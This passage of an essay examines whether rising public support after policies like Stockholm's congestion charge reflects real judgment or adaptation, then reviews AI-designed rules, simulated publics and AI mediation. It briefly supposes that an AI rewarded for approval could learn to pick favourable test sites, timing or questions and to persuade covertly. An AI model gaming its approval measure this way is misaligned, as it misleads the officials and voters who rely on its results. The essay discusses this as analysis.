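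Five cases cannot settle the matter, particularly when they differ in so many ways. They may also be unrepresentative because of how they became well known. Stockholm is famous because its result was surprising. A charge that began unpopular and stayed that way would have made a dull paper, and other cities would have had no reason to send delegations to study it.

For congestion charges, this sort of selective reporting is probably a modest problem. Few cities have introduced one, and all of them attracted attention, so there can't be many forgotten failures. Eliasson says that support rose in most of them after the charge began, including London and cities in Norway. A larger problem is that charges were introduced only where someone was able to push them through and had some reason to think they would work. Voters in Edinburgh in 2005 and Greater Manchester in 2008 rejected proposed charges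 by large majorities without trying them. Politicians there may have had worse plans, or less trust from the public, and support might not have risen as it did in Stockholm if the charges had gone ahead.

The bias could be severe for policies in general. Suppose 20 governments each try an unpopular policy, and support rises in ten places and falls in ten. If researchers write about eight of the successes and two of the failures, readers will think trying a policy raises support four times out of five. Repeal adds to the bias because governments tend to drop policies that people come to dislike, often before anyone has run a second survey. A researcher who looks only at policies that have lasted five years will therefore find mostly popular ones. Stockholm offers some encouragement to a city planning a congestion charge, but a government that expects support to rise in the same way for a basic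 income or a new voting system is relying on evidence from a handful of road tolls.

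## Whether later support is a verdict or an adjustment

Suppose a government introduces a basic income against the wishes of most voters, and five years later 60 per cent want to keep it. Their support could be a verdict reached by trying the policy, as ministers would say, or an adjustment to living under it. If people come to support almost anything they have lived under for five years, a similar majority might have wanted to keep the old system, or a third one if that had been introduced instead. Their support would then be an adjustment, and would not show that the change was good or that they would have chosen it.

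### Three reasons why support might rise

People who come to support a policy after it takes effect may have learned something, such as that a toll disrupts their lives less than they feared. They may prefer the policy because it is already in place (status quo bias). Or living under it may have changed their values (adaptation). For example, a taxpayer who used to think that everyone should work might stop minding that some people don't after ten years of knowing people who live partly on a basic income. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

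| | People learned something | People prefer what exists | People's values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When support rises | As the effects become clear | As soon as the policy starts | Gradually, over years |
| If the policy then ends | Support lasts | Support falls back | Support lasts for some time |
| Would a bad policy gain support too? | No | Yes | Possibly |

Reading about a policy's effects does not seem to teach people much. In *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, a survey experiment on alcohol, tobacco and food, the best predictor of whether people accepted a policy was whether they thought it would work. Giving people evidence that such policies work raised acceptance by only three to five percentage points, and most participants still said the policy would be ineffective after reading it. Some people may decide that a policy works because they already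 like it. Living under a policy could be more persuasive than reading about it, so learning might still explain a large rise in support.

Evidence of changed values is also hard to interpret. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes research that found attitudes towards gay people were already improving before same-sex marriage was legalised and improved much faster afterwards. Some people may have met married gay couples and found that their fears were wrong, and others may have come to terms with a law they could not change, but either response could look like a change in values.

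### The advantage of already being there

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students were told they had inherited money and had to choose between four investments. Others were told they had inherited a portfolio already largely in one of the four, and could switch at almost no cost. Students chose each investment more often when they already held it, though it should have been equally popular in both versions.

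From these results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that if two candidates would split the vote evenly with neither in office, an incumbent would win by 59 per cent to 41. They offered this as an illustration, not a theory of elections. By the same calculation, support for a policy could rise 18 points, from 41 per cent before adoption to 59 per cent afterwards, without anyone learning anything. Support in Stockholm rose 25 points over seven years, so status quo bias could in principle account for much of the rise.

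That probably overstates the bias, because it was weaker when students had strong preferences, and many people in Stockholm had firmly opposed the charge. On the other hand, Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real decisions, where people have habits and past choices to defend. It also grew with the number of options. In a race between four candidates, an incumbent could come first even if only 9 per cent would choose them in a race with no incumbent.

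*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 per cent chose the service they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 per cent chose the service they already had and 5.8 per cent chose the other group's. An evaluator who surveyed either group alone would have found majority support for the service that group already had.

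Some of this may have been reasonable, since a customer with a dependable supply might have bought equipment that needs it. Bostrom and Ord therefore reserve the term "status quo bias" for an inappropriate preference for what exists. In one experiment they cite, about 90 per cent of students kept the mug or chocolate bar they had been given at random when they could have swapped it. If the students had become fond of their mugs, keeping them wasn't a mistake.

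### Opinions that changed within days

The psychologist Kristin Laurin looked for changes in opinion that happened too quickly for people to have learned much. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she reports three studies that compared attitudes just before and just after a political change took effect.

The first concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban and 50 the following week. The second group was more positive. But both groups were small and recruited through Facebook, and because they were made up of different people, their views may have differed even before the ban.

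In the second study, 248 smokers in Ontario reported how much of their smoking they did in various places before the province banned it in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and the other 121 two days after it. Those asked before the ban gave much the same figures as the first time, but those asked afterwards remembered doing less of their smoking in the places where it was now illegal, as if to persuade themselves that they had lost little. This could make people more willing to accept the ban, though accepting it isn't the same as endorsing it.

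The third study was the strongest because it followed the same people over time. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after Donald Trump's inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, the shift appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion. It also appeared among people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration.

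These results are good evidence that some people warm to a change as soon as it happens. They are weaker evidence of how much people warm to it, because a count of people who moved up or down does not show how far they moved. There was also no comparison group of Americans without a new president, and three days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Laurin thinks people rationalise a situation when it feels real and they feel stuck with it. Stockholm's residents were not stuck with the charge during the trial, because they knew they would get to vote on it. If Laurin is right, rationalisation should have been fairly weak in spring 2006 and stronger after the charge became permanent. Support rose again after that, but by then the parties had also stopped fighting about the charge.

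People may start to rationalise even earlier. *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jiminez and Jost, 2002) argued that people find events more desirable as they come to seem more likely. In Stockholm, however, support fell as the trial approached, so anger about the broken promise must have outweighed any such effect.

### Asking people who know both

In *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all, or almost all, people who have experienced both clearly prefer. He thought it better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. In the passage that Gibbs (1986) quotes, Mill dismissed the fool's disagreement because fools "only know their own side of the question".

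Stockholm's referendum came unusually close to Mill's test. The authorities switched off the road charge before the vote, so residents had known the city before, during and after it. The 53 per cent who voted to bring the charge back were not simply voting for whatever was in force that day, since the charge was off.

Adjustment could still explain some of the support, despite the switch-off. The trial could have changed people's values, and such a change would remain after the charge was switched off. Some voters may also have come to see the charge as normal and the weeks without it as an interruption. Support rose to about two-thirds after the charge had returned, so status quo bias could have contributed to that later rise. The result was also not decisive by Mill's standard, since 53 per cent is far from "almost all".

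The main difficulty for Mill is that people who know both pleasures often choose the one he considered lower. Hales (2007) gives the example of beer drinkers who would take a can of Budweiser over a much finer ale. Mill answered that people who choose this way have lost the capacity to enjoy the higher pleasure. That may be true of some of them, but in politics the argument would be dangerous, because a reformer could use it to dismiss every experienced opponent as no longer able to appreciate the reform. Unless we can tell who is a competent judge without looking at how they voted, the test will only confirm what we already believed.

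### Sour grapes

The philosopher Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, doubts that people's satisfaction is good evidence, even when it is sincere. His example is a fox that decides some grapes are sour because it cannot reach them. The fox would have been better off with the grapes, but if all that matters is whether it gets what it wants, keeping them out of reach did it no harm.

Elster calls a desire of this kind an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. He distinguishes it from the deliberate effort of a Stoic or a Buddhist to want less, because the fox's desires change without its noticing. If people's preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so a government could not use their satisfaction to choose between policies. Elster gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, where most people in 1750 and most people in 1850 might each have preferred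 life in their own time.

Brian Barry, reviewing Elster in the London Review of Books in 1983, asked what was supposed to be wrong with acquiring a taste for what we can get. He argued that all desires have causes and that most of us adapt in this way. In his view, someone in 1850 who liked knick-knacks more and poaching less than people had in 1750 was not being irrational. He thought the fox in the fable went wrong by deceiving itself about the grapes.

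This seems right to me as a rule for reading surveys: a changed taste is less suspect than a false belief. 

A commuter who took up cycling because of a toll and now enjoys riding has a good reason to support the toll, better than that of an Ontario smoker who accepts the smoking ban because of a faulty memory.

Barry's point does not settle what to do when people in each of two systems sincerely prefer their own. Von Weizsäcker (2005) offers one way to decide between them in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*. He calls preferences adaptive if living under an arrangement can only make people like it more relative to other arrangements. He then divides change into steps and counts a step as an improvement if people prefer the new situation to the one just before it, judged by the preferences they have at that moment.

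Someone who always tired of what they had could approve every step and end up back where they started. Von Weizsäcker assumes this cannot happen to people with adaptive preferences, because each step makes them think less of what they have left behind. He then proves that, under certain further conditions, all possible arrangements can be put in a single ranking, where B ranks above A if a series of approved steps leads from A to B.

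The proof concerns one consumer choosing amounts of goods, which can change gradually. A tax rate can also change gradually, but a country can't move from a monarchy to a republic by fractions. The method also involves judging each step after people have taken it, so it can't reassure someone who fears being led, one agreeable step at a time, to a society they would now hate.

### Changes that alter the judge

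The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative in two ways, because they teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and substantially change their core preferences (definitions quoted in Friedman, 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience cannot know what it will be like, and must also choose between following their present preferences and their future ones.

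In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) extend the problem to plans that people make together. A society in which nobody needed a job might produce citizens who cared about quite different things. Today's voters could not learn from those citizens' approval whether to become like them.

Sometimes people would be content with either choice. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan, and she prefers it. If she had started with an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have preferred that one. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that people's own judgement gives no unique answer in life-changing cases of this sort. They think measures of welfare might settle some of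 these cases, although very different benefits can be hard to compare.

The strongest objection to Paul is that we can ask people who have already had the experience. If nine out of ten people like me were glad they had made a certain choice, I would have good reason to expect to be glad too. A pilot provides this kind of evidence, but it only predicts what people will think afterwards, while Paul asks why their later values should count for more than their present ones. That question matters less for a congestion charge, since a toll changes few drivers' basic values.

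Paul's answer, in a passage quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, is that discovering how one's preferences evolve has value, even if the choice brings hardship. That might be a good reason for someone to change their own life, but not for a majority to change everyone's, because the people who voted no did not ask to make the discovery.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord suggest a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that either increasing or reducing something would make matters worse, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Most possible levels are not the best, so without a good explanation we should suspect bias.

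Suppose residents of a city where driving into the centre is free reject a €5 charge. Nearly everyone would also reject the opposite change, paying drivers €5 to come in at rush hour. Residents then have to explain why zero is the right price. They may have good reasons, since a price of zero needs no cameras or bills, and some people chose their homes and jobs assuming the roads would stay free. Bostrom and Ord accept such transition costs as a possible defence, and give the example of the United States keeping its old units of measurement even though few doubt that the metric system is better.

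The test works just as well on supporters after the charge has started. Suppose most residents of a city with a €5 charge reject both €3 and €7, while most people in a similar city with an €8 charge reject both €6 and €10. Both groups probably like whatever price they have.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which takes transition costs into account. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and that a permanent treatment can raise intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so it seems people should have welcomed the treatment even without the poison.

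For a congestion charge, the equivalent of the poison could be a motorway closure that sends extra traffic through the city. The city introduces a charge that keeps queues at their usual length. If the charge stays after the motorway reopens, queues will be shorter than they were before the closure. A resident who would keep the charge at that point has a reason to support one in ordinary times. A resident who would scrap it because shorter queues are not worth the charge has a consistent reason to oppose one.

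Neither test can show that a policy is good, and both work only for something that can go up or down, such as a price, so they can't be applied to a switch to a new voting system. Bostrom and Ord say the simple test gives a less definite answer when the change is very large. They also suspect that it changes fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, perhaps because people are more used to thinking about economic change and so are already less biased.

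### People do not adapt to everything

In *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Laurin says her results suggest that polls about any new initiative will overestimate the opposition it eventually meets. Year-round daylight saving time is a counterexample. Approval fell from 79 to 42 per cent within about two months, even though rationalization is supposed to begin within days.

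People also minded the dark mornings but not the summer, which suggests that they were judging the policy. If they had been adjusting to whatever was in force, or disliking anything new, they should have felt much the same about the whole year. They might have got used to the mornings after ten years, and they knew that Congress could change the clocks back, so they may not have felt stuck. But the case disproves the claim that people will soon support anything they have to live with.

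Status quo bias and adaptation mostly push support up, so a policy that loses support has probably done so despite them. This suggests that a fall in support is better evidence of how people judge a policy than a rise of the same size.

### Four standards for endorsement

A government could require people's consent before a change, their approval afterwards, both, or the approval of people who have lived under both systems. Stockholm's charge would pass only the two standards that don't require consent beforehand.

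| Standard | Main weakness | Stockholm's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | People may misjudge what they have not tried | Fails |
| Approval afterwards | People may have adjusted to the policy | Passes |
| Approval at both times | It blocks changes that people would come to value | Fails |
| Approval by people who have lived under both | The first system or the second may have changed them | Passes narrowly |

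Requiring consent beforehand best protects people from having a change imposed on them, but it gives the existing system an advantage it may not deserve. Fernandez and Rodrik's 51 uncertain voters would reject a reform that a majority would later keep. Requiring approval both before and after is stricter still. It makes sense for changes that a country cannot undo, or that might alter what its people value, because approval afterwards is then easiest to obtain and least informative. For a toll that the city can switch off in a day, requiring both would prevent people from finding out whether they like the toll.

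The approval of people who have lived under both systems is the most informative standard for a change that works quickly and is easy to reverse. This standard becomes harder to apply as time passes. Forty years after a reform, the only people who remember adult life under the old system are nearly 60 or older. They were also younger under the old system, and may find it hard to say whether they miss the system or their youth.

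## AI systems that propose new rules, and how approval of them has been tested

People designed all the policies discussed so far. AI systems can draft hundreds of proposals, while a ministry can usually draft and test only a few at a time. Researchers have used these systems to design taxes, rules for sharing money and statements that a divided group might accept, and in some cases have asked people whether they approve of the results. These experiments resemble very small pilots, but they raise a new difficulty because the same system could write a proposal, simulate the public's reaction to it and argue for it.

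### A rule trained to win votes

*The AI Economist* (2021), an early project, trained an AI planner to set policy for a simulated economy whose workers were also AI systems. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI-designed rule on people.

Groups of four played an online game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal amount each, between 2 and 10. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so everyone is tempted to give nothing, even though the four would have more in total if they all gave everything.

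The table shows the payouts under three standard rules for a round in which the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each give all 4 of their coins. The fund therefore grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The last column gives the AI rule's share of the vote against each standard rule, across all the starting amounts the researchers tried.

| Rule | How it pays players | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule |
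|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins given | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained virtual players to play and vote like them. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to find the rule that won the most votes from the virtual players. Finally, new people each played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in four more paid rounds.

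The AI's rule mostly paid people according to the share of their coins they gave, which helped the poorer players, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It beat all three standard rules overall, although its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when the poorer players had only 2 coins each. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3 per cent of new players preferred the AI's rule.

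These voters had experienced both rules before choosing between them, just as Stockholm's voters had tried the congestion charge before narrowly approving it. They knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", so they were voting on how the rules worked, not on whether an AI should write them.

### The rule that earned more was less popular

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings instead of their votes. Four players received money from a shared pool and decided how much to give back. The money they returned grew by 40 per cent, but payments stopped if the pool ran out.

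An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that when a rule shared the pool equally, players tended to keep the money and the pool usually collapsed. When a rule paid people in proportion to what they had returned, anyone who once returned nothing was permanently excluded. The AI cut such players off for a few rounds, then drew them back with a generous payment. Under the AI, players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under the best standard rule.

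The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI's. It paid people roughly in proportion to what they had returned until the pool was nearly full, and then shared the money more equally. In the final comparison, a retrained version of the AI produced higher total earnings, but players clearly preferred the simple rule. They thought it was fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again.

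The simple rule left players more equal, and the researchers could explain it to them, whereas the researchers describe the AI's own policy as hard to understand. It is unclear which of these advantages led players to prefer the simple rule. A government that judged the two rules by total earnings would have picked the less popular one.

### Statements that a group can accept

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used AI to draft a shared position instead of a rule. In each group, about five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their system, the Habermas Machine, turned the opinions into draft group statements. The group ranked the drafts and criticised the top-ranked one, and the system then revised it.

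In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote statements as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time, and still favoured it after the researchers allowed for its greater length. The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced mediator.

People also changed their minds. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, but agreement did not increase among a separate group of participants who only read one another's opinions. The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from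 39 to 51 per cent, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But the assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the system could not check facts. Accepting a statement also commits people to much less than accepting a law. For example, someone may endorse a paragraph about fairer taxes but object once it specifies a tax rate.

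*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, who thinks optimising for consensus may conflict with letting people reason freely together. Rewarding a system for agreement can lead it to produce wording that hides a dispute. The researchers reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement.

### Sending an AI to the meeting

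*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back for the next round. Some researchers have therefore tried AI representatives that take part in discussions on people's behalf.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between four AI safety priorities. Everyone tried three methods, each on a randomly chosen topic. In one, they joined a discussion themselves. In another, an AI representative interviewed them and spoke for them, and in the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered the first two about equally fair.

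The other four members of every discussion were AI systems playing invented people, so no participant had to reach agreement with a real opponent. Participants had not tried a discussion among humans, and their opinions were evenly split when the researchers asked them to compare one with an AI representative.

Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions with simulated people. A representative won a budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner had told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. The underlying AI model also affected how close the budget came. In real use, people with better or less cooperative representatives might get more of what they wanted.

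Governments have begun to use AI in policymaking, but this has produced little evidence about public approval. Washington, D.C., deployed an online platform for public discussion in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates announced that year that it would use AI to help draft and revise laws. The most revealing case comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the city council unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillor who introduced it said it would never have reached a vote if the others had known.

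If that is right, tests that hide who wrote a rule, as the 2022 investment game did, may overstate how willingly people would accept the same rule if they knew it came from an AI. The effect may not be large everywhere, because participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues strongly endorsed the group statements even though they had been told that an algorithm wrote them.

### How far these tests resemble pilots

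In one respect, the investment game was a better test than the basic income trials. All four players in each group lived under the rule and then voted on it, including the richer player, who might lose money.

In most other respects, the game was further from a real decision. The players were volunteers from online work platforms. The game took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, and the researchers supplied the money. A player who disliked a rule could give less, but could not avoid it by hiring an accountant or moving abroad, or oppose it by starting a political party. The rule took no money from people outside the game and did them no harm.

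The starting positions were also random, and the players knew it, so a person who received 2 coins had no reason to think the others had earned their 10. In a real dispute over tax, many people believe they deserve what they have, and this could change which rule they prefer.

Some studies don't measure approval. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) used AI to write rules for counting votes when residents choose which local projects to fund, then scored the rules on real voting data for fairness and for how well they served voters. Voters could still reject a rule that scores well on both measures in a referendum because they don't understand it.

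### Simulated publics

Asking a language model what the public thinks would be much cheaper. Researchers describe a person to the model, such as a woman in her thirties, and tell it to answer a survey as she would. They repeat this with many descriptions to create a simulated public. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a simulated referendum on transport policy in Chicago, in which one AI agent represented each of the city's 77 community areas.

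Such simulations do fairly well on familiar questions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) compared them with recent American polls. The best simulator was as accurate as a poll of 75 people on questions that pollsters asked repeatedly, but only as accurate as a poll of 28 on those they asked once. A random poll of 28 people has a margin of error of about 19 points, too large to predict a close vote. A proposal that an AI has just invented is more like the questions asked once.

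Accuracy also depends on the subject. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models a Taiwanese voter's answers to some survey questions and had them predict the answers to others. The models were right 52 per cent of the time overall, but their accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on attitudes to political parties to 23 per cent on questions about sovereignty.

A simulation can get every separate question right and still misjudge a package of reforms. Suppose half the public supports a basic income and half supports a tax rise to pay for it. Half the public supports both if these are the same people, but nobody does if they are different people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) examined such combinations in two American surveys by measuring how far real people's full sets of answers were from the nearest simulated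 ones. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the real results. The models did not have those results, and stronger models came closer to the crude method, but the study shows that matching the totals for each question is not enough.

Predicting how people will react to a policy that nobody has experienced is harder still. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a real citizens' panel on whether to resume a construction project. During the real discussions, support for resuming went from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent. In the simulated discussions, it moved by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping. When the researchers asked them directly, the models could correctly state the real panel's decision, but this knowledge did not help them simulate its members.

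Simulated people may also agree too readily. When Anthis and colleagues asked simulated citizens to discuss rules for groups of AI agents, every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity because the participants already agreed. The researchers switched to having the participants divide a budget because this forced them to disagree.

A further problem is that, according to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), it is unclear whether models reproduce opinion from a particular period or a blend of several. A forecast of endorsement needs the opinions of people who have lived with a policy for years. Few surveys have followed opinion before and after a change, as Stockholm's did, so models have few examples of this to learn from. They have many more examples of what people say about policies they have never tried.

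The virtual players in the two games are the best evidence on the other side. In the pool game, they accurately predicted how much real people would earn under the simple rule, even though none of the people they imitated had played under it. But the researchers had trained them on hundreds of recordings of closely related games, and each player made only one kind of decision. They also predicted behaviour rather than approval, and the simple rule's popularity surprised the researchers.

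### The best of a hundred proposals

When an AI produces many proposals, one of them is more likely to be good. Testing many proposals also makes the best result misleading, even if every test is run honestly.

Suppose an AI writes 100 versions of a reform. Their true effects on support average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The government pilots them all, and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what comparing two groups of 300 people would produce. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 5 points, because 3² + 4² = 5².

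With a bell-shaped distribution, the highest of 100 results is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner shows a gain of about 12.5 points. But it probably won partly through luck. The best estimate of its true gain is:

expected true gain = measured gain × 3² ÷ (3² + 4²) = 12.5 × 0.36 = 4.5 points

If the original version of the reform had 42 per cent support, the winning version would appear to have 54.5 per cent but could expect only 46.5 per cent. Relying on the higher figure, the government would call a referendum and probably lose it.

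| Proposals tested | Winner's measured gain | Winner's expected true gain | Overstatement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

Testing more proposals is still worthwhile, since the winner's true gain keeps rising. With 100 proposals, a winner with this result has only about a 3 per cent chance of reducing support. But the score used to pick the winner tends to overstate its true gain. Journals create the same bias when they publish only the most striking trials of nudges, but an AI can produce the whole set of trials in an afternoon if it tests proposals on simulated people.

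The Habermas Machine may write 32 statements, predict how each member of the group would rank them, and use a simulated election to pick the winner (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). This selection process contributed most to its success. Real people then judged the winning statements, so the process did not inflate the published results. Koster and colleagues likewise tested their final voting rule on new players.

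Simulated voters make this problem worse because their errors are systematic. If a simulator overestimates how much people like tax rebates, the search will keep choosing proposals with rebates, however many simulated voters are added. Something similar happened in the investment game, where the researchers trained a second AI on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, it learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the richer one, which should have won a majority. But the richer human players stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Across all conditions, 57.2 per cent of participants preferred the rule trained on human behaviour.

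### When the proposer can persuade

Luck would mislead even a neutral proposer. An AI trained to win approval might also learn to choose favourable test sites, as Chinese local governments and ministries did, or favourable questions. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. For example, if people approve more when asked on the day a payment arrives, a system rewarded for approval will tend to ask them then.

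Asking people to imagine a possible future could change the opinions it is supposed to measure. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a possible future. In one experiment, participants spent about six minutes writing about a long wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training. In another, participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read an expert's story and people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

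| Change in policy attitudes, in standard deviations | Against the expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

A shift of 0.54 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 71st, which is a large effect for a few minutes of writing. The effect on attitudes to science funding came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. The two experiments measured attitudes differently, so the gap between the topics may be smaller than it looks.

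This helps explain why covert AI persuasion had little effect on political views, including views on basic income, in the eight-week field experiment. Many people had probably heard arguments about basic income before, whereas almost nobody has a settled opinion on a voting system that an AI has just invented. AI persuasion may therefore work best on proposals for new institutions. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and a change produced by six minutes of writing may not last.

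Such stories could also improve people's judgement if they are realistic, because voters find it hard to imagine life under a policy they have never tried. But someone has to choose what happens in them. A story about basic income could follow a nurse who retrains as a doctor or one whose taxes rise sharply, and both would be realistic.

AI can also influence the record of people's views in a less obvious way, by putting those views into words. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political questions and had AI models write paragraphs expressing them. When invited to edit the paragraphs until they matched their opinions, participants changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. Those who left a paragraph unchanged may have been satisfied with it or may not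 have bothered to edit it, and a government that consulted the public through such a tool could not easily tell which.

### What AI could add

Governments may still have reason to consider AI's proposals. Reformers usually choose from a short list of familiar ideas, whereas the rule that won the investment game combined parts of several political traditions in a way its designers had not specified. An AI could also search through packages of linked reforms, which Alexander thought piecemeal reformers would miss.

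Simulations can reveal side effects before a policy affects real people. In *LLM Economist* (2025), AI citizens with different preferences elected a new tax planner every year, and majorities sometimes exploited minorities. The simulation can't show how often that would happen in a real country, but it could give a government reason to check for the problem in a pilot. A simulated public may be accurate enough to rule out the worst 80 of 100 proposals, even if it can't reliably choose between the best two.

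AI could also make consultation much faster. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and the public helped to redesign the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new system, which weighed ten factors, but the redesign took 20 years. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds. If AI could shorten even the routine parts of such a process, governments could consult people on many decisions they now make without asking anyone.

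### The dispute of November 2026

In these experiments, people decided whether to accept or reject what the AI produced. Koster and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their results did not support "AI government", and that elected officials should still put policy into practice. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually give up more control than that.

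Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show it is safer. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

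Critics said this could lead step by step to the loss of free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that the report had confused governing society with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Castro suggests the executives may disagree less in practice than their language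 implies.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best where almost everyone agrees on the goal, as they do about reducing road deaths. That agreement makes a good safety record a strong argument for the cars. There is no similar measure for a tax system or a constitution, because people disagree about what these should achieve. In the pool game, players did not even prefer the rule that earned them the most money in total.

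Under Amodei's distinction, an AI that drafts a tax law for voters to accept or reject is completing a task. The distinction would be harder to maintain if the same AI also chose the pilot sites, predicted the vote and wrote the arguments on both sides.

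## How to test endorsement of a large redesign

An AI system can propose a reform and leave the testing to others. Suppose one suggests that a region of a million people replace its property tax and income-tested benefits with a land tax that funds a dividend for every resident. A property tax covers both land and buildings, but a land tax covers only the land, so building on an empty plot doesn't raise the owner's tax.

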